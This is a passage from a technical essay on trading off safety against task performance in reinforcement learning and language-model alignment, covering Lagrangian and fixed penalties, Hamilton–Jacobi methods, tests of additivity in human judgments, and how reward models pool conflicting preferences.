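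With the summed reward, waiting at the corner earns 0 and pushing through earns 1 − λ. The robot always pushes through if λ is below 1 and always waits if λ is above 1. The best multiplier is exactly 1 for every β between 0.5 and 1, but then both actions earn 0, so every policy earns the same summed reward, including the right policy and the one that always pushes through.

With the same states and actions, any scalar reward makes some deterministic policy at least as good as every other, so no reward can make waiting two-thirds of the time the only best policy. Skalse and Abate showed that a weighted sum can't reproduce the whole ranking either.

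Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even for Alice, but Bob can exploit her unless she also plays each move a third of the time. Similarly, every policy earns the same total when λ is 1, but the algorithm keeps λ there only if the policy is the right one.

Constrained training can therefore still work if λ keeps changing. Szepesvári argues that λ should adapt faster than the policy. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should choose the first action half the time. When λ adapted faster, the policy settled at one half, though slowly and after some oscillation. When the policy adapted faster, it kept swinging between always and never choosing the first action. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers that used two speeds made the policy adapt faster. He had not seen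 a complete proof that the method works when λ adapts faster.

Designers may also dislike a policy that relies on chance. Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to defend in an autonomous car because it complicates accountability and explanation. Little randomness is needed, since with n limits some best policy randomises in at most n states. But avoiding it altogether is computationally difficult. Even checking whether a non-random policy exists that meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

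### An exception for language models

Language-model training usually adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty can make a frozen multiplier work because it breaks ties between policies. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which studies the range of perspectives that models express, proves a result of this kind. If a limit restricts the model without requiring an exact match, some fixed penalty has the same unique solution as the limit.

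In the crowded corner example, suppose the starting policy pushes through half the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy for a given λ then pushes through with odds of e^(1 − λ) to 1. When β is 0.75, the robot should push through a third of the time, or at odds of 1 to 2. Freezing the multiplier λ at about 1.69 gives those odds.

But if β falls to 0.6, the robot should push through two-thirds of the time, and the right multiplier is about 0.31. A frozen multiplier fits only one mix of starting states or, for a chatbot, one mix of prompts. A model that meets its limit in training could therefore exceed it if users send more dangerous requests.

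*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) bases a training method on this exception. It computes the best multiplier first and then trains the model once on the resulting single objective. Most methods still alternate between updating the multiplier and training the model. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the best policy has an explicit formula for any fixed multiplier, but practical algorithms only approximate that policy before updating the multiplier again.

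### Limits on every run

An average limit can hide a few terrible runs, because it ignores whether accidents cluster, just as a fixed penalty per accident does. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compares three kinds of limit on a run's total cost:

- An expectation limit requires the average total to stay within the budget.
- A chance limit requires the probability of exceeding the budget to be at most δ.
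- An almost-sure limit requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1.

Each also has an "anytime" version, which applies to the running total at every step, so an agent can't exceed the limit early and make up for it later.

Expectation limits are the easiest to compute with. If the agent may randomise, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. For every other kind of limit, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with randomisation.

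McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by allowing a small overrun. For problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of limits, it finds a policy that performs at least as well as the best one within the budget but may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. It runs in polynomial time, and McMahan proves that nothing fundamentally better is possible unless P = NP. The algorithm works mainly by giving the agent a budget for the rest of the run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides how much budget it will have in each state that might come next. A limit on the whole run then becomes a simple check at each step. The algorithm gave the first polynomial-time approximations for chance limits and for combinations of different kinds of limit.

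The kind of limit can matter more than the algorithm that enforces it. *Saute RL* (2022) includes the remaining safety budget in the state so that the agent can respond when the budget runs low. The table gives results from training on Car Goal, where a simulated car must reach a target while avoiding hazards. The Lagrangian method limits average cost, and the CVaR method limits the average cost of the worst runs.

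| Method | Task reward | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté earned about 3% less task reward than the Lagrangian agent and had no safety cost in at least 99% of runs. The Lagrangian agent was barely safer than the agent without a safety limit, so it was a weak baseline on this task.

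### Carrying the worst value forward

Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which come from control theory, score each run by its worst safety margin instead of a sum over time. Suppose the margin measures how far the robot is from a collision at each step, with negative values for a collision. One run has margins of 0.9, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first has the higher total, 2.5 against 1.4, but it includes a collision. The second scores higher under Hamilton–Jacobi methods because its worst margin is 0.3, compared with −0.1 for the first.

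The algorithm can still learn one step at a time. In an environment without randomness, it uses the rule

safety value now = the smaller of (margin now) and (best safety value reachable next)

A positive value means that the agent can avoid a collision for the rest of the run. A later success cannot cancel an earlier collision, as it could if rewards were summed.

The worst margin is still a single number for each run. Engineers could express it as a sum of undiscounted rewards, as they could with a curve over the running total. They would record the worst margin so far in the state and make each step's reward the change in that value.

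Combining the worst margin with a task also requires memory. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) score a run by the smaller of its best task reward and its worst safety margin. In one of their examples, a robot should cross a minor hazard only to reach a target. Its current position doesn't show whether it has already reached the target, so position alone can't determine whether it should cross. They therefore add the best reward and worst margin so far to the state, and prove that no other information about the past would help.

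In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to tasks with ordinary cumulative rewards. Apart from a discounting term, their rule is

joint value = the smaller of (reward now + expected joint value next) and (safety value)

For example, an action with a task value of 80 and a safety value of −20 scores −20. An action with a task value of 50 and a safety value of 200 scores 50, so the agent picks the second.

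The cap can also distort choices between safe actions. If one action has a task value of 80 and a safety value of 60, and another has 70 and 90, the agent picks the second, although both are safe and the first performs better. To prevent this, Rao and colleagues multiply all the safety margins by a large constant K. Their sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ) × highest reward / ((1 − γ) × δ)

where δ is the smallest margin that any of the safe policies keeps, measured before scaling. With γ = 0.99, a highest reward of 1 and δ = 0.1, K is 1,010. Like a finite penalty that stands in for strict priority, K grows without limit as the relevant safety difference shrinks. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a large K can make training unstable, so in practice they tune it by hand to be as high as possible.

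They prove that, under certain assumptions, learning reaches the best performance available to any policy that stays safe forever, even against an adversary who disturbs the system. The proof depends heavily on one of these assumptions, that every action that might lead out of the safe region has a clearly negative safety value. Without it, their rule could miss a small chance of disaster, because it averages the safety value over random next states and a good margin in most of them could outweigh a disaster in another.

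Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks with adversarial disturbances. They trained each method five times per task and ran each trained agent 300 times. The table shows average reward, with average cost in brackets, for four of the tasks. The other two methods are Lagrangian versions of the standard algorithms PPO and SAC.

| Task | JointSAC | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
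|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 1,056 (0.00) | 1,016 (1.38) | 1,046 (17.06) |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03. At least one Lagrangian method earned more reward than JointSAC on five of the 11 tasks, usually at a higher cost. The figure of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 across the five training runs, which implies that nearly all of it came from one run that went badly wrong.

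*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which restrict an agent to an estimated safe set, often make it too cautious, with few safety violations but also low rewards. These methods also need a continuous safety margin at every step, such as a robot's distance from a wall, and a chatbot's answer has no obvious equivalent.

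### Fixed penalties and adjusted multipliers

Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark in which simulated robots pursue goals among hazards, made Lagrangian training a standard baseline. *GUARD*, a 2023 benchmark, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest of those it compared, but they struggled to learn the task at all with robot arms. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every update within the limit, earned about as much reward as training without limits but was less safe on complex robots.

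The size of λ explains much of this behaviour. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reports that agents break the limit during training if λ is too small and learn slowly if it starts too large. Adjusting λ automatically creates another problem, which *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) tries to fix. Because λ accumulates past violations, it keeps rising until the agent meets the limit, and by then it is too high. The agent becomes overcautious, λ falls too far, and the violations return.

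PID Lagrangian training adds two terms to the ordinary Lagrangian update, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. Engineers use the same combination, called PID control, in thermostats and cruise control. The method set a new record on Safety Gym. But in the *Saute RL* experiments, PID and ordinary Lagrangian training did not differ significantly, even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal, PID lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both older updates as special cases and reduces oscillation further in simulation.

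*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the right fixed penalty varies between environments. The study covers agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience, without further training. The researchers tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five environments, and looked for the largest that kept average return above 75% of its level without a penalty. That multiplier was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. A penalty that is acceptable in one environment can therefore reduce return by a quarter or more in another.

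When the multiplier could adjust, it peaked at 25–46% of that maximum. In the navigation and speed-limit tasks, it peaked within three episodes and then slowly declined. A fixed penalty can't be strict at first and more lenient later. Adjusting the multiplier still required tuning, because the researchers used the same sweep of fixed values to set its upper bound.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to language models, using its learned harm cost alongside a helpfulness reward. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, using a moving average of recent harm scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, gives the update as

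ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × λ × average cost

where α is the step size and a positive average cost means that the model exceeds the limit. With α = 0.1 and an average cost of 0.5, a multiplier of 2 rises by about 11% and a multiplier of 0.2 by only 1%, so the price of harm responds slowly when it is low. Both methods also divide the total by 1 + λ. When λ is 4, helpfulness gets 20% of the weight and harm 80%.

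Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Nine very safe answers with a cost of −1 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0. This is the same reversal as in the four-run example, with harmless chats taking the place of RR.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of several later methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, keeps the average limit but leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

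*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier but changes the order of the updates. In a test on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier repeatedly before each update to the model, which is the order Szepesvári recommends. The algorithm also caps the multiplier. If the limit is so hard to meet that the multiplier stays at its cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty.

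*Certifiable Safe RLHF* returns to a fixed penalty on purpose. It objects that Lagrangian guarantees hold only for an average over the policies produced during training, and developers can't average the parameters of a large model. Its objective is

expected helpfulness − λ × max(0, expected cost above the limit)

The penalty applies only while the model exceeds the limit. In the crowded-corner example with β at 0.75, the only best policy would then be to wait two-thirds of the time, for any fixed λ above 1. This doesn't contradict Szepesvári's argument, because the penalty depends on the average over all runs and so isn't a reward for any single step.

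The method's formal guarantee requires λ to be at least the highest reward divided by the permitted violation. With rewards of up to 10 and a permitted violation of 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. The researchers use a moderate value instead and report that it keeps safety high. The limit applies to the average cost, so nine very safe answers can still offset a harmful one.

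## Do people's judgments meet the conditions?

The cancellation tests treat every answer as a true preference. But judges misread things, get tired and sometimes change their answer when they see the same pair again, so a researcher has to rule out ordinary mistakes before concluding that no sum fits their preferences.

### Mistakes that look like violations

Double cancellation links the yes-or-no answers to three comparisons. If the first two answers are the same, the third must match them. Of the eight possible patterns of answers, only yes-yes-no and no-no-yes break this condition.

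Suppose a judge's preferences are perfectly additive, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The judge's true pattern always differs from one of the forbidden patterns in a single answer and from the other in two. The chance of an apparent violation is therefore

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

A table with four levels of safety and four of helpfulness allows 16 of these tests, so this judge will fail one or two of them on average. A researcher who requires judges to pass every test would often reject one whose preferences really are a sum of separate values for safety and helpfulness.

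Passing can also be misleading. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer passes 75% of the time, because six of the eight patterns are allowed. A pass on a small table can mislead even when the answers contain no mistakes, as Mallows and Vanderbei's counts showed.

Taking a majority vote doesn't help. Suppose one judge answers yes, no, no; a second answers yes, yes, yes; and a third answers no, yes, no. Each judge passes, but the majority answers are yes, yes, no, which fails.

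### One test, step by step

Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, avoids the majority problem by classifying each person's own pattern. In one example, 109 people studied a list of words and tried to recall them on four trials. The two attributes are the trial and the word, and the outcome is whether the person recalled that word on that trial. (The table captions call the data simulated, so the example is more useful for its method than for its finding.)

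1. Sort people by pattern. Each person shows one of the eight patterns, two of which violate double cancellation.
2. Count the passes. In this case 88 of the 109 people passed, or 81%.
3. Choose a starting belief about θ, the probability that a person passes. Karabatsos gives each pattern the same small weight, which makes the starting belief a Beta(3, 1) distribution with an average of 75%.
4. Update it. Adding 88 passes and 21 failures gives Beta(91, 22), with an average of 80.5%.
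5. Compare hypotheses. The probability that θ is at least 0.75 rises from 58% to 92.5%. The odds rise from about 1.4 to 12.3, and the ratio between them, called the Bayes factor, is 9.0.

Karabatsos then tries stricter thresholds and rejects any whose Bayes factor is below one-tenth. He rejects a threshold of 0.9 and describes the support for double cancellation as moderate.

Even the 81% pass rate is generous, because equal results count as "at least as good" in this experiment, which makes passing easier. If every word had an independent 50% chance of recall on every trial, the same share of people would pass. Single cancellation is much harder to satisfy by luck. Only 32% of people would pass that test with random recall, but 68% did.

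The Bayes factor also depends on how the analyst combines data from different people. When Karabatsos treats each person as a separate case and multiplies the results, the same 88 passes give a factor of about 120,000 instead of 9.

### Order-restricted tests

Researchers can learn more by repeating each comparison. Suppose a judge answers each of the three comparisons 100 times and says yes 54, 53 and 48 times. If researchers count only the more frequent answer to each, the judge violates double cancellation. An order-restricted test instead finds the probabilities that satisfy the condition and are closest to the data, which here are 54%, 53% and 50%. A judge with a 50% chance of saying yes would do so 48 times or fewer in 38% of such experiments, so there's no real evidence of a violation. With the same percentages from 10,000 answers to each comparison, the chance of a result that low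 would be about 1 in 30,000.

Standard significance tests are designed for claims that two quantities are equal, so their usual error rates are wrong for inequalities like these. Clintin Davis-Stober published a method in 2009 that gives the correct error rates, and Karabatsos and others have worked on Bayesian versions.

These methods can still go badly wrong, as a simulation of exam results shows. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the true probabilities meet every cancellation condition. In *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016) simulated students who followed this model exactly, and others whose answers depended on two separate abilities. Their test estimates probabilities that obey single cancellation, generates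 imaginary data from them, and rejects the condition if the students' answers fit those probabilities much worse than the imaginary data do.

The test rejected every data set with two abilities. It also rejected every data set from the Rasch model, whether there were 250 students or 500. Heene and colleagues take this as evidence that fitting a Rasch model does not establish real measurement. But their simulated probabilities obeyed single cancellation by construction, so a simpler explanation is that the test is far too sensitive.

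*ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) offers free software for a related check that reports the share of tests that appear to fail. When Heene and colleagues tried Domingue's method, 27% of tests appeared to fail for the Rasch data and 28% for the data with two abilities. A violation rate of 27% therefore means little unless we know what rate to expect from people who satisfy the conditions.

*Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* estimates that expected rate by simulation. The comparison often missed the violations the researchers had built into their data when there were 250 people, but it worked quite consistently with 1,000.

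A sum also requires more than double cancellation, and testing each of Ng's further patterns separately would produce many false alarms. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) provides a single test of all the cancellation conditions.

### Judgments about gambles

Expected rewards also require consistent choices between gambles, and here the evidence against people is stronger. Karabatsos reanalysed an experiment by Michael Birnbaum in which 124 people chose between gambles, twice each. One pair was

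- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first gamble is better because it offers at least as high a chance of beating any given amount. Birnbaum also showed people the same two gambles with some of the chances split up, so that a 90% chance of $96 became a 5% chance of $96 and an 85% chance of $96. People chose the better gamble both times in only 54 of 245 pairs of answers, and switched from one gamble to the other in 167.

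People switched in 68% of cases, which random mistakes can't explain. If they had the same preference both times and chose the option they preferred more often than not, they would switch in less than half of cases. The way the gambles were written must therefore have changed their choices.

A third test concerns the independence axiom, which implies that a payment common to both gambles shouldn't affect the choice between them. People chose between two gambles. One gave a 10% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $44, and the other gave a 10% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $98. Both paid $2 the other 80% of the time. In a second version, the $2 was replaced with $110, and in 74 of 244 cases people changed their choice. This result is easier to excuse, because mistakes in about 19% of answers would produce it.

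People also do poorly when they price gambles one at a time. In an experiment by Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, one gamble offered a 20% chance of $96 and otherwise paid nothing. Another offered the same chance of $96 but otherwise paid $6. Only 15 of 31 people put a higher price on the second, though hardly anyone would choose the first if they saw both together. This is a reason to be wary of safety and helpfulness scores that judges give to one answer at a time.

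Perceived risk may not be additive. In the 1980s, the psychologists Clyde Coombs and Paul Lehner used conjoint measurement to study how risky people find gambles. Their bilinear model multiplies a score for each outcome by a weight for its probability, so increasing the size of a loss adds more risk when that loss is more likely.

### Mexico City's airport

Experiments with small sums of money may not be a good guide to how officials would weigh safety when they have time and expert help. In the early 1970s, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to decide how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes how the analysis for that decision compared strategies on cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and access time. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 2014), a chapter from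 a textbook first published in 1976, uses the analysis as a case study.

Before combining the six scores, Keeney and his colleague Richard de Neufville checked with officials whether trade-offs between two attributes depended on the levels of the others, and whether choices between gambles on one attribute depended on the levels of the rest. The answers supported Keeney's form of utility, which can be either a sum or a product.

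As with two attributes, utility is a sum only if the attributes' constants add up to 1. The officials' judgments gave these values:

| Attribute | Constant |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.60 |
| Cost | 0.48 |
| Safety | 0.35 |
| People displaced | 0.18 |
| Noise | 0.18 |
| Access time | 0.10 |

The attributes' weights add up to 1.89, so the analysts used the multiplicative form, with k at about −0.88. An airport with the best capacity and safety but the worst of everything else gets a utility of 0.77, not the 0.95 that a sum would give. For the officials, doing well on one attribute made doing well on another less important, as it did for the small company that could survive an accident or a missed deadline but not both.

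These preferences would still have passed every cancellation test, because a multiplicative utility like this one conflicts with a sum only when ranking gambles. Airport planning involved many gambles, since nobody knew how traffic or accident rates would develop.

The study shows that officials can answer such questions about safety, and that checking the conditions before adding can change the result. It doesn't show that unaided judgments are this consistent. A decision analyst points out inconsistencies and helps the client resolve them, whereas a hurried labeller's choices are recorded uncorrected.

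### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people would reject the ministry's questions. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they wouldn't give up for any benefit. People with such values also tended to consider a small violation as bad as a large one.

A large enough penalty for unsafe outcomes can rank any finite list of outcomes the same way as strict priority for safety, so people's refusal to trade safety for task performance isn't evidence against adding the two on one scale. But it prevents researchers from measuring an exchange rate between them.

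People may also refuse to answer because answering makes them look bad. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) described a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's life-saving operation and spending the money on other hospital needs. Readers condemned the administrator for choosing the other needs, and they also thought less of one who saved the child after thinking about it for a long time. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of an administrator who took longer. A labeller who has to say how much helpfulness would justify a harmful answer is in a similar position to the administrator weighing a child's life against money.

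Many of these refusals weaken in some conditions. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people became more willing to trade when the harm was small or unlikely, and after they tried to think of counterexamples to their own rule. Someone who makes an exception for unlikely harms is closer to applying a very high exchange rate than to giving one value strict priority.

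Governments routinely make such trades. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which values a statistical life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks. But the agency's price is based on many small risks, and it isn't obvious that it should apply to an AI system that might help someone carry out an attack.

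### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Some preference datasets contain two labels for each pair of answers, one for which is more helpful and one for which is less harmful. Researchers can't use these labels to find out whether people's preferences are additive, no matter how many labels they have.

Cancellation conditions concern the overall ranking, which these datasets don't record. If one answer is both safer and more helpful, then a sum, a product of positive scores and strict priority for safety all rank it first. If one answer is safer and the other more helpful, the two labels don't determine which is better overall. The labels may show that models' harmful answers tend to be less helpful, but they don't show whether people value helpfulness less when an answer is harmful.

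*Safe RLHF* also collected overall judgments for comparison. Labellers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference. This could happen if labellers trade helpfulness against safety at different rates, even if each labeller's overall preference is exactly a weighted sum of the two.

A direct test would have people choose between answers from a grid of safety and helpfulness levels. Only pairs in which one answer is safer and the other more helpful require a trade-off. A three-by-three grid has 9 such pairs, and a four-by-four grid has 36. Writing the answers is the hard part, because a change that makes an answer safer often makes it less helpful.

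None of the studies of people described so far applied this kind of test to AI answers, so it is still unknown whether people's judgments of safety and helpfulness satisfy double cancellation. Jaipersaud and Creager's 252 conflicts between goals and harms form a suitable table, with 14 rows and 18 columns, but a language model made the judgments in their study.

### Options that people can't compare

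All of these tests assume that a judge can rank every pair of answers. But a judge comparing a safer answer with a more useful one sometimes can't say that either is better. If a labelling form has an option for such cases, it is usually "tie".

As in Fishburn's example of the $1,000 grant, a judge may have no preference between two answers and still have none after the safer one is made slightly safer. The two answers then aren't really tied, and no single score fits the judge's preferences. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others call them incomparable.

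Several scores together can represent judgments that a single score can't. Suppose a judge thinks one unit of safety is worth between 1 and 3 units of performance, and prefers one answer to another only if it comes out ahead at every rate in that range. Answer A is 2 units safer than answer B, but B performs 3 units better. B comes out ahead at a rate of 1 and A comes out ahead at a rate of 3, so the judge prefers neither.

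| Exchange rate | A against B | A with 0.5 more safety, against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 behind | 0.5 behind |
| 2 | 1 ahead | 2 ahead |
| 3 | 3 ahead | 4.5 ahead |

The judge has no preference between A and B, either before or after the improvement. If A were 4 units safer than B, A would be ahead at every rate, and the judge would prefer it.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can respect every preference a person has, but it also ranks options that the person leaves unranked. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly. In that representation, one gamble is at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

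In the example, every utility in the set is a sum of safety and performance, so additivity is not the condition that fails. An engineer who trains on an exchange rate of 2 gets a reward that agrees with all of the judge's preferences but also ranks A above B, which the judge never did.

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a single objective function. When a person can't choose, existing systems tend to treat the answer as uninformative or as a near tie, although the person may be torn between aims that can't be traded off. Eckersley suggests using either a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked, or a probability for each ranking, such as 70% that A is better than B.

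Leaving pairs unranked can break a cycle of preferences, but Eckersley proves that one unranked pair is never enough. For example, someone might accept every step in Norcross's series of harms but insist that one death is worse than any number of headaches. If they decide instead that the death and the headaches are incomparable, the other steps still imply, by transitivity, that the death is less bad than some number of headaches. To avoid the contradiction, they also have to leave at least one of those steps unranked, such as the comparison between some number of broken ankles and a larger number of sprains.

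An agent with a partial order still needs a way to decide what to do when its best options are unranked. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, and considers none of them ideal. Doing nothing may itself be one of the unranked options, as when a delivery robot is stopped in the middle of a road.

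## What does a reward model learn when the conditions fail?

In the nine-run ranking that no sum fits, the faster run ranks higher in the two small trade-offs, where the runs differ by one step in both speed and clearance. The run with more clearance ranks higher in the large trade-off, where they differ by two steps in both. An additive reward model must get at least one of these three comparisons wrong, and the mix of training pairs determines which.

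Suppose 80% of judges share each preference, and an engineer fits an additive Bradley–Terry reward to 100 comparisons. Most are between neighbouring options, so each small trade-off comes up 45 times and the large one only 10 times. Let d₁ and d₂ be the reward gaps for the small trade-offs and d₃ the gap for the large one, each positive when the reward agrees with most judges. Adding the gaps cancels every score, so

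d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0

The best fit is d₁ = d₂ = 0.69 and d₃ = −1.39.

| Preference | Judges who share it | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on time over medium, late | 80% | 67% |
| Medium, early over wide, on time | 80% | 67% |
| Wide, late over narrow, early | 80% | 20% |

The model gets both small trade-offs right and the large one badly wrong. A test set with the same mix would hardly show this, because the model picks the majority's choice in 90% of comparisons. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. If all three trade-offs were equally common, the best fit would set every reward gap to zero. If the large one were the most common, the fit would reverse both small ones.

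A more flexible model, with a separate score for each run, can match all three percentages, but only if its training data includes the large trade-off. The wide, late run and the narrow, early run are next to each other in the judges' ranking, so no chain of other preferences determines their order.

### Cycles that no reward can fit

A more flexible reward model doesn't help when the pooled preferences form a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

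Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these rates to measure the conflict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rate of two-thirds requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps should therefore add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any reward r,

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The best a reward can do is tie all three answers and predict 50% for every pair.

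Dong and colleagues measure such failures by excess loss, which is how much worse the reward predicts choices than someone who knew every true percentage would. A reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and then scores that list. They prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

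The embedding loss comes from different answers that have the same representation. The agreement cost is the error that remains after fitting the reward to the percentages that can be recovered from the representation.

If the representation makes A and C look identical, they must get the same reward, although two-thirds of the judges prefer C. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so it wins half the time against the merged pair. Giving all three answers the same reward fits that result perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss disappears, but the cycle becomes visible and all the excess loss is agreement cost. The total excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in natural-log units in both cases.

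Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on embedding loss and agreement cost. As a representation draws more distinctions, the bound on embedding loss falls and a bound on agreement cost rises. They tested this with pretrained sentence encoders on people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the number of dimensions increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

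That intermediate minimum is weaker evidence against rich representations than it looks. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that the simpler one made, the best possible fit can't get worse, because the reward doesn't have to depend on the extra detail. A higher total error must therefore come from how the researchers fitted the rewards or from limits they placed on them. The split is still useful for diagnosis, because when most of the error is agreement cost, a better encoder won't remove it and engineers have to look at who is disagreeing and why.

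Training the representation and the reward together doesn't solve the problem. On artificial data, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting the reward and shifting the answers towards those with high rewards, and the total excess loss rose. They also prove that this process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same reward.

### Judges who use different criteria

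Judges may disagree because they apply different criteria. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the judge's income or mood, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.

Pooling pairwise judgments provably amounts to an election under a rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of its comparisons that it wins. If every pair is equally common in the data and the model can give each answer its own score, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda counts.

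Suppose half the labels compare answers on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. A recipe for a poison wins every helpfulness comparison with a polite refusal and loses every harmlessness comparison, so the two tie if they are the only answers compared. Adding a third answer can break the tie in favor of either one.

| Third answer | Recipe wins | Polite refusal wins |
|---|---|---|
| A rude refusal, worse than the polite one on both criteria | 50% | 75% |
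| A botched recipe, worse than the original on both criteria | 75% | 50% |

How much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm in the reward depends on which other answers are in the dataset, even though nobody has changed their mind about the recipe or the polite refusal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across the criteria. With two criteria, the pooled reward therefore ranks answers by

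w × harmlessness percentile + (1 − w) × helpfulness percentile

where w is the share of labels that are about harmlessness. Pooling thus produces an additive ranking even if no judge would add the two attributes, and the number of labels collected for each sets the weights. Percentiles also flatten extremes. The most harmful answer in a dataset scores only one place below the next most harmful, however much worse it is.

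The pooled ranking matches average utility if hidden context affects every answer with the same kind of random noise. Otherwise it can differ, even when most judgments on every pair favour the answer with the higher average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. Those users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, which lowers the reward for mentioning it, even though the few who need the grant would gain far more than the others lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues, like Whitfill and Slocum, prove that no method can always recover average utility from choices alone.

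### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot conversations. Judges chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which criterion applied in the combined data. They then measured how often each model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched human judgments of helpfulness.

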